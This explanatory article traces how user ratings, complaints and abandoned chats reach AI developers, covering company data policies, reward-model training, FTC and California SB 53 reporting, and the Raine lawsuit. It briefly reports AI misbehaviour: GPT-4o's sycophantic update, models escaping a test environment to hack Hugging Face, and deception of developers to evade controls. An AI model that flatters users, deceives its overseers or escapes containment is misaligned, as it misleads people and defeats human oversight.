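# How user complaints and ended conversations reach AI developers and change their models

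## The signals users give and how they can change a model

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot run on large language models, programs that produce text using patterns learned from a very large body of text. Companies test these models before release, but users give them tasks that no tester tried, and some of the answers are wrong, rude or useless. Users' reactions to a bad answer are one of the main ways a developer can find out about it.

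Correcting an assistant does not normally change the underlying model. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, and these stay fixed while people chat. The user may get a better answer after correcting the assistant, because each answer depends on the conversation so far, but the next user starts with the same model. A complaint has an effect beyond its own chat only if it leaves a record and the developer uses it.

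Explicit feedback is a signal the user gives on purpose through a feedback tool, such as a thumbs-down, a report or an email. Implicit feedback is a signal the developer infers from what the user does or writes in the chat, such as a correction, a rephrased request or leaving. The field uses these terms loosely. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the heart emoji on Meta's chatbot as an implicit signal, although users have to press and hold a message to leave one, which makes it explicit by the definition above. The paper also lists signals users don't give on purpose, including whether they continue the conversation, the tone of their next message, and whether they come back the next day.

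### One complaint and what it leaves behind

In a hypothetical case, a user keeps invoices in a spreadsheet and asks an assistant for a formula that adds up the ones from March. The formula covers only 1 to 30 March, so it misses the last day of the month. The user notices that the total is too low, writes "that's wrong", presses thumbs-down under the formula, and closes the window just as a second attempt appears.

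The thumbs-down is the easiest trace to count. It marks one answer as bad but gives no reason. Some products ask for a reason. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a research chatbot on a public Meta website where a thumbs-down opened a short menu. The invoice user would probably have picked "Nonsensical / Incorrect", which narrows down the problem a little but doesn't mention the dates.

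Most bad answers never get a thumbs-down. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed over 227,000 BlenderBot 3 conversations. About 31% of users rated at least one message, but they rated only 4% to 5% of the bot's messages. Crowdworkers (people paid per small task online) then judged a sample, three to a message, and found 17.5% of the unrated messages bad. If the samples are representative, users' thumbs-downs caught only about 6% of the messages that crowdworkers would call bad.

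The same crowdworkers disagreed with many of the complaints. They judged 53.2% of the replies that users had marked "nonsensical" to be good, against 82.5% of unrated replies, so the marked replies were more likely to be bad, though by less than one might expect. Trolling does not seem to explain the disagreement, since the share judged good was slightly higher in ordinary conversations (54.4%) than in hostile ones. Many of these complaints may still have been justified, because someone who reads a transcript afterwards may not know what the user needed. In the invoice case, a crowdworker without the spreadsheet could easily pass the faulty formula.

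*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) adopts a scheme with one class for praise and four for negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error without correcting it, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for clarification. The paper also separates the polarity of feedback (good or bad) from its content (what was bad). The message "that's wrong" has polarity but almost no content. If the user had written "it leaves out 31 March", the developer would also have had the user's explanation of what was wrong.

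The conversation log stores the chat's messages, times, model version and any ratings. It is the most useful trace in this case because anyone who knows spreadsheets can read the request and the formula and find the fault in a minute. The model version also shows whether the model that made the mistake is still in use. But the log contains the spreadsheet only if the user uploaded it, and the product and the user's settings determine whether the company keeps the log or lets staff read it.

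Then there is the silence at the end. An abandoned chat is a conversation the user stops without saying whether the need was met. The invoice user may have given up, or may have glimpsed the second formula, seen that it was right and copied it. A perfectly satisfied user also tends to just stop typing. (If the assistant itself closes the chat, a model-ended conversation, the silence is not even the user's choice.)

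Across many users, leaving carries some information. On Meta's chatbot, Han and colleagues found that a rise of 10 percentage points in a user's first-day thumbs-down ratio was associated with 7% lower odds of still being active in the second week, after controlling for factors such as the number of prompts on the first day. This correlation concerns whether people return to the product, and it doesn't show why any one chat stopped. In a study of its Copilot chatbot, Microsoft found that dissatisfied users often voice frustration or switch topic. But the study sampled only conversations that users had rated, so it missed people who left without giving a rating. This is selection bias, the error that arises when the cases observed differ systematically from those not observed.

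### What the developer can do without retraining

The quickest fix is to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. For the invoices, the developer might add, "To total a month, include every date before the first day of the next month." This leaves the model's parameters unchanged and takes effect as soon as the developer deploys it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a real case. Two days after an update to GPT-4o finished rolling out, the company changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to curb the model's flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model.

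A filter, a separate program that checks an answer before the user sees it, also takes effect at once. BlenderBot 3's filter combined a safety classifier with a list of keywords, and when it flagged a reply, the bot changed the subject instead of sending it. Filters are better at catching insults than errors in formulas. To catch the March error, a filter would have to recognise a subtly wrong date range, which takes about as much skill as writing the right one, unless it can run the formula on sample data and check the total.

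That check would also make a good test case, consisting of a small sheet with one invoice dated 31 March, the user's request, and the correct total. Adding it to the developer's test suite doesn't immediately change the answers users get, but it helps the developer decide whether to release the next model and can keep catching the same error for years. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, it had no release test for sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. It began adding such tests afterwards.

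Ratings can influence a release even if no model trains on them. In an A/B test, randomly chosen users get one of two versions of a product. OpenAI runs small A/B tests before a launch and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A thumbs-down from a user trying the new model counts slightly against releasing it.

Before working on date ranges, a developer will want to know how common the problem is. It can find out by building a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories. Microsoft's version starts from rated chats. A language model extracts what users wrote when they were pleased or annoyed, condenses those remarks into a scoring guide, and uses the guide to score other conversations. The method reached a weighted F1 score of 77.4, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 100 is perfect agreement with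 users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Asking GPT-4 directly got 74.1, so most of the performance came from the language model and the guide added a little.

Finding complaints in raw chat is harder. When Liu and colleagues had the small model GPT-4o-mini label every user turn in full conversations, it found 36% of the turns that contained feedback and was right about 61% of the turns it flagged. Newer models may well do better, but a count from such a classifier is rough. A classifier can start on stored logs the same day. It doesn't fix the model by itself, but it can find several hundred complaints like the one about March, which is closer to the amount that training needs.

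### What has to wait for a later model

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes its parameters. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with an answer for the model to imitate. The invoice user didn't supply such an answer, so somebody has to write the correct formula. Liu and colleagues instead had a stronger model write a new answer for training, based on the original request, the bad answer and the user's complaint. If the complaint is just "that's wrong", the stronger model has very little to work from.

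Shuster and colleagues summarise a companion experiment that shows how much the extra content helps. Crowdworkers talked to chatbots that could search the internet and gave several kinds of feedback. One of the bots, an earlier BlenderBot, began with 33.2% good responses. Using good-or-bad labels to choose among its candidate replies raised that to 36.1%, and training on written comments raised it to 37.0%. Training on better responses that the workers wrote themselves gave 40.3%, and feedback on the particular step that had failed, such as a poor search query, gave 42.0%. The workers were paid to give this feedback, and hardly any ordinary user will diagnose a search query, so the ranking is more informative than the sizes of the gains.

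In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a request without needing an example answer to learn from. Each answer gets a score, called the reward signal, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A program could score a formula by checking the total, but no program can score a condolence letter that way, so developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer and use its predictions as the score.

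The usual training material for a reward model is preference pairs: two answers to the same request, with a label for the one a person preferred. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose the reward model gives A, the correct March formula, a score of 2.0 and B, the faulty one, a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that people will choose A 82% of the time. If a person does choose A, the training penalty is −ln(0.82), or about 0.20, and the scores change only a little. If the scores were reversed, the model would predict A only 18% of the time and the penalty would be about 1.70, so training would adjust the scores much more strongly toward ranking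 A above B. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the prediction or the penalty, because both depend only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself.

A thumbs-down does not fit this formula, because it marks B as bad without identifying a better answer A. The developer can pay an annotator to compare B with a fresh answer, or show users two answers side by side and ask them to choose. For their user signal, Han and colleagues used single messages instead of pairs. They labelled each message 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, and trained a model to predict the probability of a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages got one, so they raised the share of hearts to 10% in a training set of a million examples. This scheme does not record a thumbs-down separately, so the faulty formula gets a 0, as does every good answer that nobody reacted to.

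Developers then combine several rewards. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, both scored by reward models trained on annotators' pairs, and tried weights of 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. OpenAI had added thumbs data as another reward signal in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew. Among a million examples, one user's complaint about March has almost no effect. The model is changed by whatever large numbers of rated answers have in common, which may be their tone rather than their date ranges.

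### How long the wait is

Researchers were building chatbots to learn from their users before ChatGPT existed. In *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019) made a "self-feeding" chatbot that estimated, turn by turn, how satisfied the other person was. If the estimate was high, it stored the person's reply as an example to imitate; if it was low, it asked "What should I have said instead?" and stored the response. Periodic retraining raised its accuracy at picking the right reply out of 20 from 30.3% to 39.7% when it had started from 20,000 human examples, but only from 44.7% to 46.3% when it had started from 131,000. The users in this study were crowdworkers. BlenderBot 3, released in August 2022, applied the idea with the public. Shuster and colleagues called this continual learning, but explained in a footnote that training happens in successive large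 batches and that the live model does not update as people talk to it. Xu and colleagues trained its successor, BlenderBot 3x, on conversations from August to November 2022. In June 2023 they reported 94.4% good responses, against 85.3% for the original. The training used crowdworkers' labels as well as users' ratings, so the improvement cannot be attributed to users alone.

In commercial products the gap varies widely. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, updates its models far more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle in which the company collects users' responses to its coding model Composer, turns them into reward signals, adjusts the parameters, runs regression tests and releases the result, as often as every five hours. For Tab, its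 model for suggesting edits, Cursor says that rolling out a new version and gathering the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The company moves quickly because this sort of training works best on data from the current model, and even day-old complaints concern a model that has since changed.

Cursor reported that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% in an A/B test of Composer 1.5, but it gave no margin of error. Cursor also tracks whether the code its model wrote is still there later, which developers of chat assistants can rarely do with their models' answers. If the invoice user pastes a formula into a separate spreadsheet, for example, the assistant's developer has no record of whether it stayed there.

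## Reporting inside the product: what company documents say

When the invoice user clicks thumbs-down, the developer's own privacy policy, help pages and usage rules determine how much of the chat is sent with the click, how long the company may keep it and whether it may train on it. These documents are good evidence of what a company allows itself to do, but weaker evidence of what its staff usually do, because so many of the sentences use the word "may".

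### What the buttons send

In its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic asks people who find an answer "potentially inaccurate, biased, or harmful" to email its usersafety address or press the "report issues" thumbs-down button in the product. People use the same button to report a wrong date range and a dangerous medical answer, so Anthropic has to sort the reports afterwards.

According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down makes the company store the entire related conversation for up to five years. Anthropic separates the record from the user's ID, such as an email address, before using it. It may then use the record to check how well its services work, do research, study user behaviour or train models. The record leaves out raw content from connectors, which let Claude read from services such as Google Drive. If the invoice user had connected the spreadsheet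 that way, Anthropic would get the request and the faulty formula but not the sheet, unless somebody had pasted rows into the chat. Someone reading the record without the sheet could easily miss the error.

Removing the ID protects the user but makes the complaint harder to investigate. Anthropic promises not to combine feedback with the user's other conversations, so if the same person runs into the March error in five chats and rates each one, the company presumably sees five unrelated complaints. It also can't easily write back to ask for the spreadsheet, as it could if the person had emailed. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), in the version effective that February, lists names, contact details and message contents among the data the company collects from people who write to it. But staff who read an email see only as much of the chat as the sender pastes in.

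OpenAI asks users to sort some reports as they submit them. After pressing thumbs-down, a ChatGPT user can choose "Safety or Legal concern" from a list of issues if the answer may break the law or OpenAI's terms. A separate web form takes reports about shared links, forum posts and GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build. OpenAI says its Model Quality team may review reported websites and other content, and may apply filters so that ChatGPT stops relying on unreliable sources. These documents rarely link a user's report to such a specific kind of fix.

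OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says that staff may review flagged content and that the company will tell people whether it acted on their report, "as appropriate". OpenAI also reserves the right to act against people who misuse the complaints process, for example by sending manifestly unfounded notices. This rule concerns reports that content breaks the law or OpenAI's rules, so it is unlikely to affect someone who gives a response a thumbs-down.

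### A rated chat and an unrated one

Suppose the invoice user has switched training off in Claude's settings. On the same day, they ask for the March formula in two separate chats and rate the answer in only one.

The unrated chat stays in the user's history until they delete it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* says the company will then remove it from its back-end systems within 30 days. Anthropic won't train on this chat unless its automated systems flag it for safety review. If they flag it as breaking the usage rules, the company may keep the chat for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven, and may use the material to train models for its safety team.

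When a user rates a chat, Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to five years and may train its models on it. The rating overrides the user's setting for that chat only. The terms don't distinguish between thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or between ratings with and without a written comment.

Anthropic promises not to train future models on deleted chats, but it also keeps feedback for five years. Its help pages don't explain which rule applies when a user rates a chat and then deletes it. Once the company has unlinked the feedback record from the user's account, it may have trouble finding that record.

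OpenAI makes the same exception. It may train on the entire conversation behind a rating even if the user has opted out, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, which gives no storage period for that conversation. OpenAI may use messages to its support desk to improve its models only if the user has left training on. A ChatGPT user who has opted out can therefore complain to support without contributing to training, although a support ticket is a slow way to report an error such as a bad formula.

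The exception also skews the data that developers train on. Suppose 1,000 chats come from users who allow training and 1,000 from users who have opted out, and both groups rate 5% of their chats. The developer may train on all 1,000 chats from the first group but only the 50 rated chats from the second. Rated chats then make up 100 of 1,050, or 9.5%, nearly twice their true share. A developer can correct for this if it knows which group each chat came from, but it still can't train on the opted-out users' unrated chats, including the ones they abandoned.

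### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Until 2025 Anthropic did not train on consumer chats by default. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* called this an "opt-in" approach with an exception for ratings, which the company pointed out in a dialog box whenever a user gave feedback. Anthropic's February 2025 policy had the same exception and two more, for chats flagged for safety review and for users who had explicitly agreed to training.

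Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced on 28 August that users would choose whether to allow training on their chats. New users would choose at sign-up. Existing users had until 8 October to choose in a pop-up window, and after that date they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. If a user allowed training, Anthropic could keep the data for five years instead of 30 days. The change applied to new chats and resumed old ones, but not to commercial services.

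Anthropic calls this giving users a choice, while outside readers saw a change of default. Writing for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online terms, Wheeler (2025) described it in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* as a move from opt-in to opt-out. *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), a note to clients from the law firm Goldfarb, likewise warned that users who object must select the option to refuse. Both Anthropic's description and the outside one are fair. Every user was asked, but those who clicked through without changing anything ended up sharing their chats.

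The change greatly increased the amount of implicit feedback that Anthropic can train on. Under the old terms, Anthropic could normally train on a message such as "that's wrong" only if the user had rated the chat or agreed to training. Now it may use such messages, along with rephrased requests and chats that stop, from any consumer who has not declined. Users can switch the setting off later, and Anthropic will then leave their old and new chats out of future training. It won't remove the data from training runs in progress or models it has already trained.

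Summaries of such changes need checking against the earlier text. The exception that lets Anthropic train on reported content despite an opt-out was already in its privacy policy of February 2025, and Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* does not list it among the changes of July 2026. But ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy* (2026), a record from a service that monitors companies' terms, presents the July version as expanding what Anthropic may train on despite an opt-out, and gives reported content as an example. According to the record's label, a model wrote the summary and no person read it. Anthropic now stores feedback for less time than the 10 years given in an older help page, *How long do you store personal data?*

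### Organisations, and the three companies side by side

For business customers the default is the opposite, and Anthropic does not normally train on chats from Claude for Work or on traffic through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. But the commercial version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* makes the same exception for ratings. A single employee who presses thumbs-down can put a confidential chat in Anthropic's feedback store for up to five years and make it available for training.

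Owners of Team and Enterprise plans can prevent this with a setting called "Rate chats", which turns off the thumbs buttons for the whole organisation, according to Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Team and Enterprise plans*. Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Claude Console* describes a similar switch on the site where programmers manage their use of Claude. Law firms and hospitals have an obvious reason to turn ratings off. If many of them do, Anthropic will get few ratings from some of the places where wrong answers do the most harm. Anthropic doesn't say how many organisations have switched ratings off.

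OpenAI makes the same distinction in its defaults. According to *Data controls in ChatGPT*, training is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, under a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". It is off by default for ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces and for the API.

Google gave human review more prominence in its terms for the Gemini assistant. In the 2025 version of its *Gemini Apps Privacy Hub*, Google told users that human reviewers read some chats, and asked them not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google kept reviewed chats for up to three years, separately from the user's account, and deleting the original chat did not delete the reviewed copy. If a user switched off the activity setting, Google still stored new chats for up to 72 hours, partly to process any feedback.

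| | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Google (Gemini, terms of 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How to report an answer | Thumbs-down ("report issues") or email | Thumbs-down, then a list of issues; web form | Thumbs-down; separate option for legal issues |
| Training on personal accounts | Yes, unless the user declines | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user switches activity off |
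| Rated chat after an opt-out | Company may train on the whole chat | Company may train on the whole chat | Company keeps new chats up to 72 hours, partly to process feedback |
| Storage | Rated chats up to 5 years | No period given for rated chats | Human-reviewed chats up to 3 years |
| Human review | Possible for flagged chats | Possible for flagged or reported content | Reviewers read some chats |
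| Business accounts | No training by default, except on rated chats; owners can switch ratings off | No training by default; API customers must switch feedback sharing on | No training or human review without permission |

The periods in the storage row are not directly comparable. Anthropic's five years start when a user rates an answer. Google's three years applied to chats that reviewers had looked at, which could include chats that nobody had complained about.

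### When the assistant runs inside another company's product

Many people use these models through other companies' products and never visit Claude or ChatGPT. Suppose an accounting-software company builds an assistant on Claude through the API, and the invoice user asks for the March formula there. That company designs the screen, so it decides whether to offer a thumbs-down button and where to send the feedback. Anthropic's February 2025 policy leaves the handling of personal data in such apps to the commercial customer and refers users to that company's privacy policy.

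The user may not know that Anthropic made the model. Anthropic requires consumer-facing chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but the disclosure does not have to mention Anthropic, Claude or the particular model. Anthropic's usage rules apply to these end users, and in principle they could write to its usersafety address, but they would first have to find out which company made the model.

If the user does press a button, the click goes to the accounting company. Its staff can add an instruction about month-ends to their system prompt, which fixes the formula for their own customers but does not alert Anthropic to the error. They can also pass the complaint on to Anthropic, for which they need the exchange itself. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a standard limit of 30 days for API inputs and outputs. If the company reports the error after six weeks, Anthropic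 will normally have deleted its copy, so the investigation depends on whether the company kept one.

Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic normally stores nothing. Since June 2026, it has kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models, the Mythos class, for 30 days, even for most of these customers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) says this is to detect misuse that shows up only across many requests. By default no employee can read the stored conversations, and a small set of approved reviewers can open them only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. A faulty invoice formula would not trigger a flag, so these logs are of little use for investigating ordinary complaints.

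OpenAI lets API customers share more if they want to. *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes a thumbs-down button in the Playground, a page where programmers try out models. The button appears only if an owner of the organisation has switched on feedback sharing, and it can send OpenAI the conversation up to that point, including uploaded files. Only members of the organisation see the button, not the accounting company's own customers.

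An owner can also choose to share the inputs and outputs of live traffic, and OpenAI offers some organisations free use in return. They can get up to 1 million tokens (word fragments used to measure usage) a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones, while lower-tier customers get a quarter of those amounts. Shared traffic would include implicit feedback such as the message "that's wrong", because the user's next message goes to the model like any other. It would not include explicit feedback such as a click on the accounting company's own thumbs-down button, unless the company had written its software to put ratings into the prompt.

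### The privacy cost of a complaint

The terms cover the whole conversation, although people who report a bad answer usually have only that answer in mind. Someone who describes an illness over forty messages and then reports a wrong train fare also sends the company the messages about the illness. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes a way for users of its consumer product to send only the faulty exchange.

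Removing the user ID cuts a chat's link to an email address but leaves any personal details in the text. The invoice chat could still contain the names of clients, what they owe and the user's bank details. Anthropic says that it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data, and OpenAI says that it takes steps to reduce the amount of personal information in its training sets. Neither reports how much remains. Mistral AI, a French developer, says in *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* that anyone who files a report gives it the right to use the reported input and output to improve its services, anywhere in the world, for as long as intellectual property rights last.

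*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), by Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford, is the broadest independent review of such terms. They coded the privacy policies of six American developers, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept chats indefinitely. King and colleagues also found that the policies often left out essential information about what the companies do. The review relies on the companies' own documents, so it can show gaps and broad permissions but not how often a company uses those permissions.

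When a user has left training on, a rating gives the company little that it could not already use, apart from a longer or more certain storage period. Users who opted out lose more, because each complaint requires them to give up that protection for the chat they are reporting. Some will decide that reporting a bad formula isn't worth it, and those with the most private conversations have the most reason not to report. This would be another source of selection bias in ratings, but its size is unknown because it depends on complaints that people never made.

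### How many reports anyone reads

Anthropic and OpenAI publish almost nothing about what happens to ordinary complaints. None of the policies and help pages above gives the number of thumbs-downs the company receives, the share that a person reads, or the number that lead to a change. Counting is possible, since Meta's researchers counted ratings for BlenderBot 3, though it had far fewer users.

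The large numbers in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* do not measure user complaints. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material and received 620 government requests for user data other than the content of chats. The first figure counts reports that OpenAI sent, which may have started with either its own automated detection or a user. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* comes closer to counting complaints. It uses standard tables and is published under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online services to account for the notices they receive about illegal content. That count excludes complaints like the invoice user's, because a wrong sum for March is not illegal content.

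The documents therefore cannot show whether a thumbs-down is more likely to change anything than an email, or whether written comments get more attention than clicks alone. Ratings could still have an effect even if people read very few of them, because developers can use them in A/B tests and reward signals without anyone reading them.

Outsiders can test one small part of the process by filing reports and waiting for replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, did this with ChatGPT and published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Brandstätter (2025), in *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*, covered the findings on 30 October 2025, while the European Commission was considering stricter rules for ChatGPT. The reports concerned harmful answers, such as a dangerously restrictive diet plan, which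 deserve a reply more than a spreadsheet error does.

With only twenty reports, even a random sample with one reply would be compatible with a true reply rate as high as about 25%. The group also counted replies, and OpenAI may have read a report, or added the conversation to its training data, without writing back. A sender who gets no reply can't tell whether this happened.

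## Complaints made outside the product: regulators, courts and incident databases

People who hear nothing back from an AI company can complain to a regulator, sue, or add their case to a public database. These complaints tend to involve death, injury, money or privacy rather than minor errors, and the developer doesn't always see them.

### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Anyone can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. FedScoop (2025) published a file of complaints about AI chatbots. One complaint was that OpenAI keeps user data indefinitely while claiming to delete it, and another was that shared links exposed private ChatGPT conversations. Gizmodo requested a year of complaints about ChatGPT and learned that the FTC had received 93. Some were about subscriptions that were hard to cancel or scams on fake ChatGPT sites. Others were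 about the model's answers, including bad instructions for feeding a puppy and for cleaning a washing machine, which led to a sick dog and burned skin. Some people reported mental health problems.

Complaints to the FTC go into Consumer Sentinel, a database for law enforcement agencies. FedScoop, which had not verified the claims in the complaints, reported that the FTC doesn't respond to each one. A complaint probably reaches OpenAI only if an agency decides to act on it. By then, the agency may be asking a general question about company practice based on many complaints, and OpenAI's engineers would not get the chat that led to any one of them.

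Organisations can also file complaints, and they usually ask for more than individuals do. In March 2023 an advocacy group, CAIDP, asked the FTC to require independent assessments of OpenAI's GPT products and to make it easier for people to report incidents with GPT-4 (Fortune, 2023). By July the FTC was investigating OpenAI and had sent it a 20-page letter, according to a later Fortune report (2023). The letter demanded, among other things, records of the complaints people had sent OpenAI about false statements by its chatbot. So a regulator can get a company's complaint files, which the public can't. The FTC would not comment on the investigation, and the order of events doesn't establish that CAIDP's complaint prompted it.

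In September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they handle chatbots that act as companions, especially for children and teenagers. The agency asked how they test for harm before and after release, process what users type, make money from engagement and enforce their own rules. It used its 6(b) power, which is for studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, so the companies had to supply information but did not have to change anything. The FTC does not appear to have published a report from the study yet.

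OpenAI and Meta announced their restrictions on conversations about suicide a week before these orders, according to Stocktwits' *Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI Among Companies Facing FTC Inquiry*. The orders therefore did not prompt the restrictions, unless the companies knew the orders were coming.

The FTC has since opened two further routes. On 1 July 2026 it invited consumers and businesses to describe experiences of "the suppression of accuracy" in AI systems, as part of a proposed policy statement on deceptive AI output. Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Inquiry into AI ‘Ideological Bias’ Draws First Amendment Objections* (2026) reported that comments closed at the end of that month. The agency is also investigating whether OpenAI, Anthropic and others broke the laws against unfair and deceptive practices. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*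 cites an unnamed source who expected the investigation to look at harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control. In October the FTC issued subpoenas to both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Unlike a 6(b) study, this investigation could end in a case against a company. No public information connects it to complaints from individual users.

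### Incident reports under California and EU law

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, lets both the public and developers report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The reporting portal is open, and Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center describes the reports as confidential.

Hardly any complaint about a chatbot will qualify as an incident under the statute. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists three kinds of incident: tampering with or theft of a model's parameters that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The statute adds a fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A risk is "catastrophic" only if it involves more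 than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. One person's death after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not count, unless someone could argue that the developer had lost control of the model.

According to the text at Counsel Stack, a report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved a model in use inside the company. The list doesn't include the prompt, the answer or the model version, so a developer who received only the four required items would struggle to reproduce the failure.

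According to a California Assembly analysis, developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and Cal OES will publish only an aggregated, anonymised yearly summary, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Because so few events qualify, outsiders could hardly use that summary to connect a change in a model to a report.

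SB 53 did not cover a large incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers its narrow scope a mistake. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI itself has asked the state to require developers to monitor models for such conduct during training or testing. Widening the law in these ways would not help someone with a complaint about an ordinary chat. California is still working out how to apply the law, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report from November 2026, argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance well beyond its borders.

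In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to notify a national authority of any serious incident, normally within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died. High-risk systems include software for hiring and credit scoring, but usually not general chatbots. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Users can't file either report, but Article 85 allows anyone to complain to a national authority that a company has broken the Act. The duties on high-risk systems have been postponed to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so nobody can yet trace a change in a product to an Article 73 report.

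### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database collects publicly reported harms from any developer's AI systems. Anyone can submit a case, including anonymously, and the result is public. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the database with eleven other systems for reporting AI problems, including the forms run by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The table gives some of the results, along with figures for a new reporting system the team built, also called FLARE-AI.

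| Reporting system | Anonymous reports | Required fields (total) | Coordinates with other organisations | Allows public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, content form | No | 6–9 (12–15) | No | No |
| OpenAI, security form | No | 4 (7) | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, security form | Yes | 5 (9–20) | Yes | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | 7 (19) | No | Yes |
| CERT (software security) | Yes | 13 (23–29) | Yes | Yes |
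| MITRE ATLAS (attacks on AI) | No | 15 (53) | Yes | No |
| FLARE-AI | Yes | 6 (17–30) | Yes | No |

The database publishes its cases but doesn't send them to developers, who have to look for them. Many entries come from news stories that the developer has probably read already. If the developer later changes its model, a reader of the database can't tell whether the entry, the news story or the original complaint influenced the change. The database is more useful for checking whether something similar has happened before, perhaps with another company's product.

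### Raine v. OpenAI

Unlike a database entry, a lawsuit gets the developer's attention, but only someone with a legal claim can bring one. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, after the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam. Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a statement from the plaintiffs' side, alleges that ChatGPT validated his plans, encouraged him and helped him. The parents claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they also allege that OpenAI uses technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

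On the same day, OpenAI published a post about improvements it hoped to make to its safeguards, including better blocking of harmful content and easier access to emergency services. The new restrictions on conversations about suicide followed within about two weeks.

The changes followed the complaint, but the timing of the post doesn't establish whether the complaint caused them. OpenAI can hardly have devised those plans in one day, so at least some of the work must have started before the Raines filed. The suit may still have led the company to publish sooner or promise more. After that day, the lawsuit, the press coverage and soon the FTC all put pressure on OpenAI to do much the same thing. Separating their effects would require internal documents showing what OpenAI had planned and when, or a candid account from the people who made the decision.

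OpenAI denies that it is responsible for Adam Raine's death, and no court has decided whether ChatGPT's design was defective or caused the death. The two sides have also argued over the record. OpenAI gave the court chat transcripts under seal, and OpenAI (2025) said in December that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. Outsiders who read only a selection of the messages can't judge how the whole conversation went.

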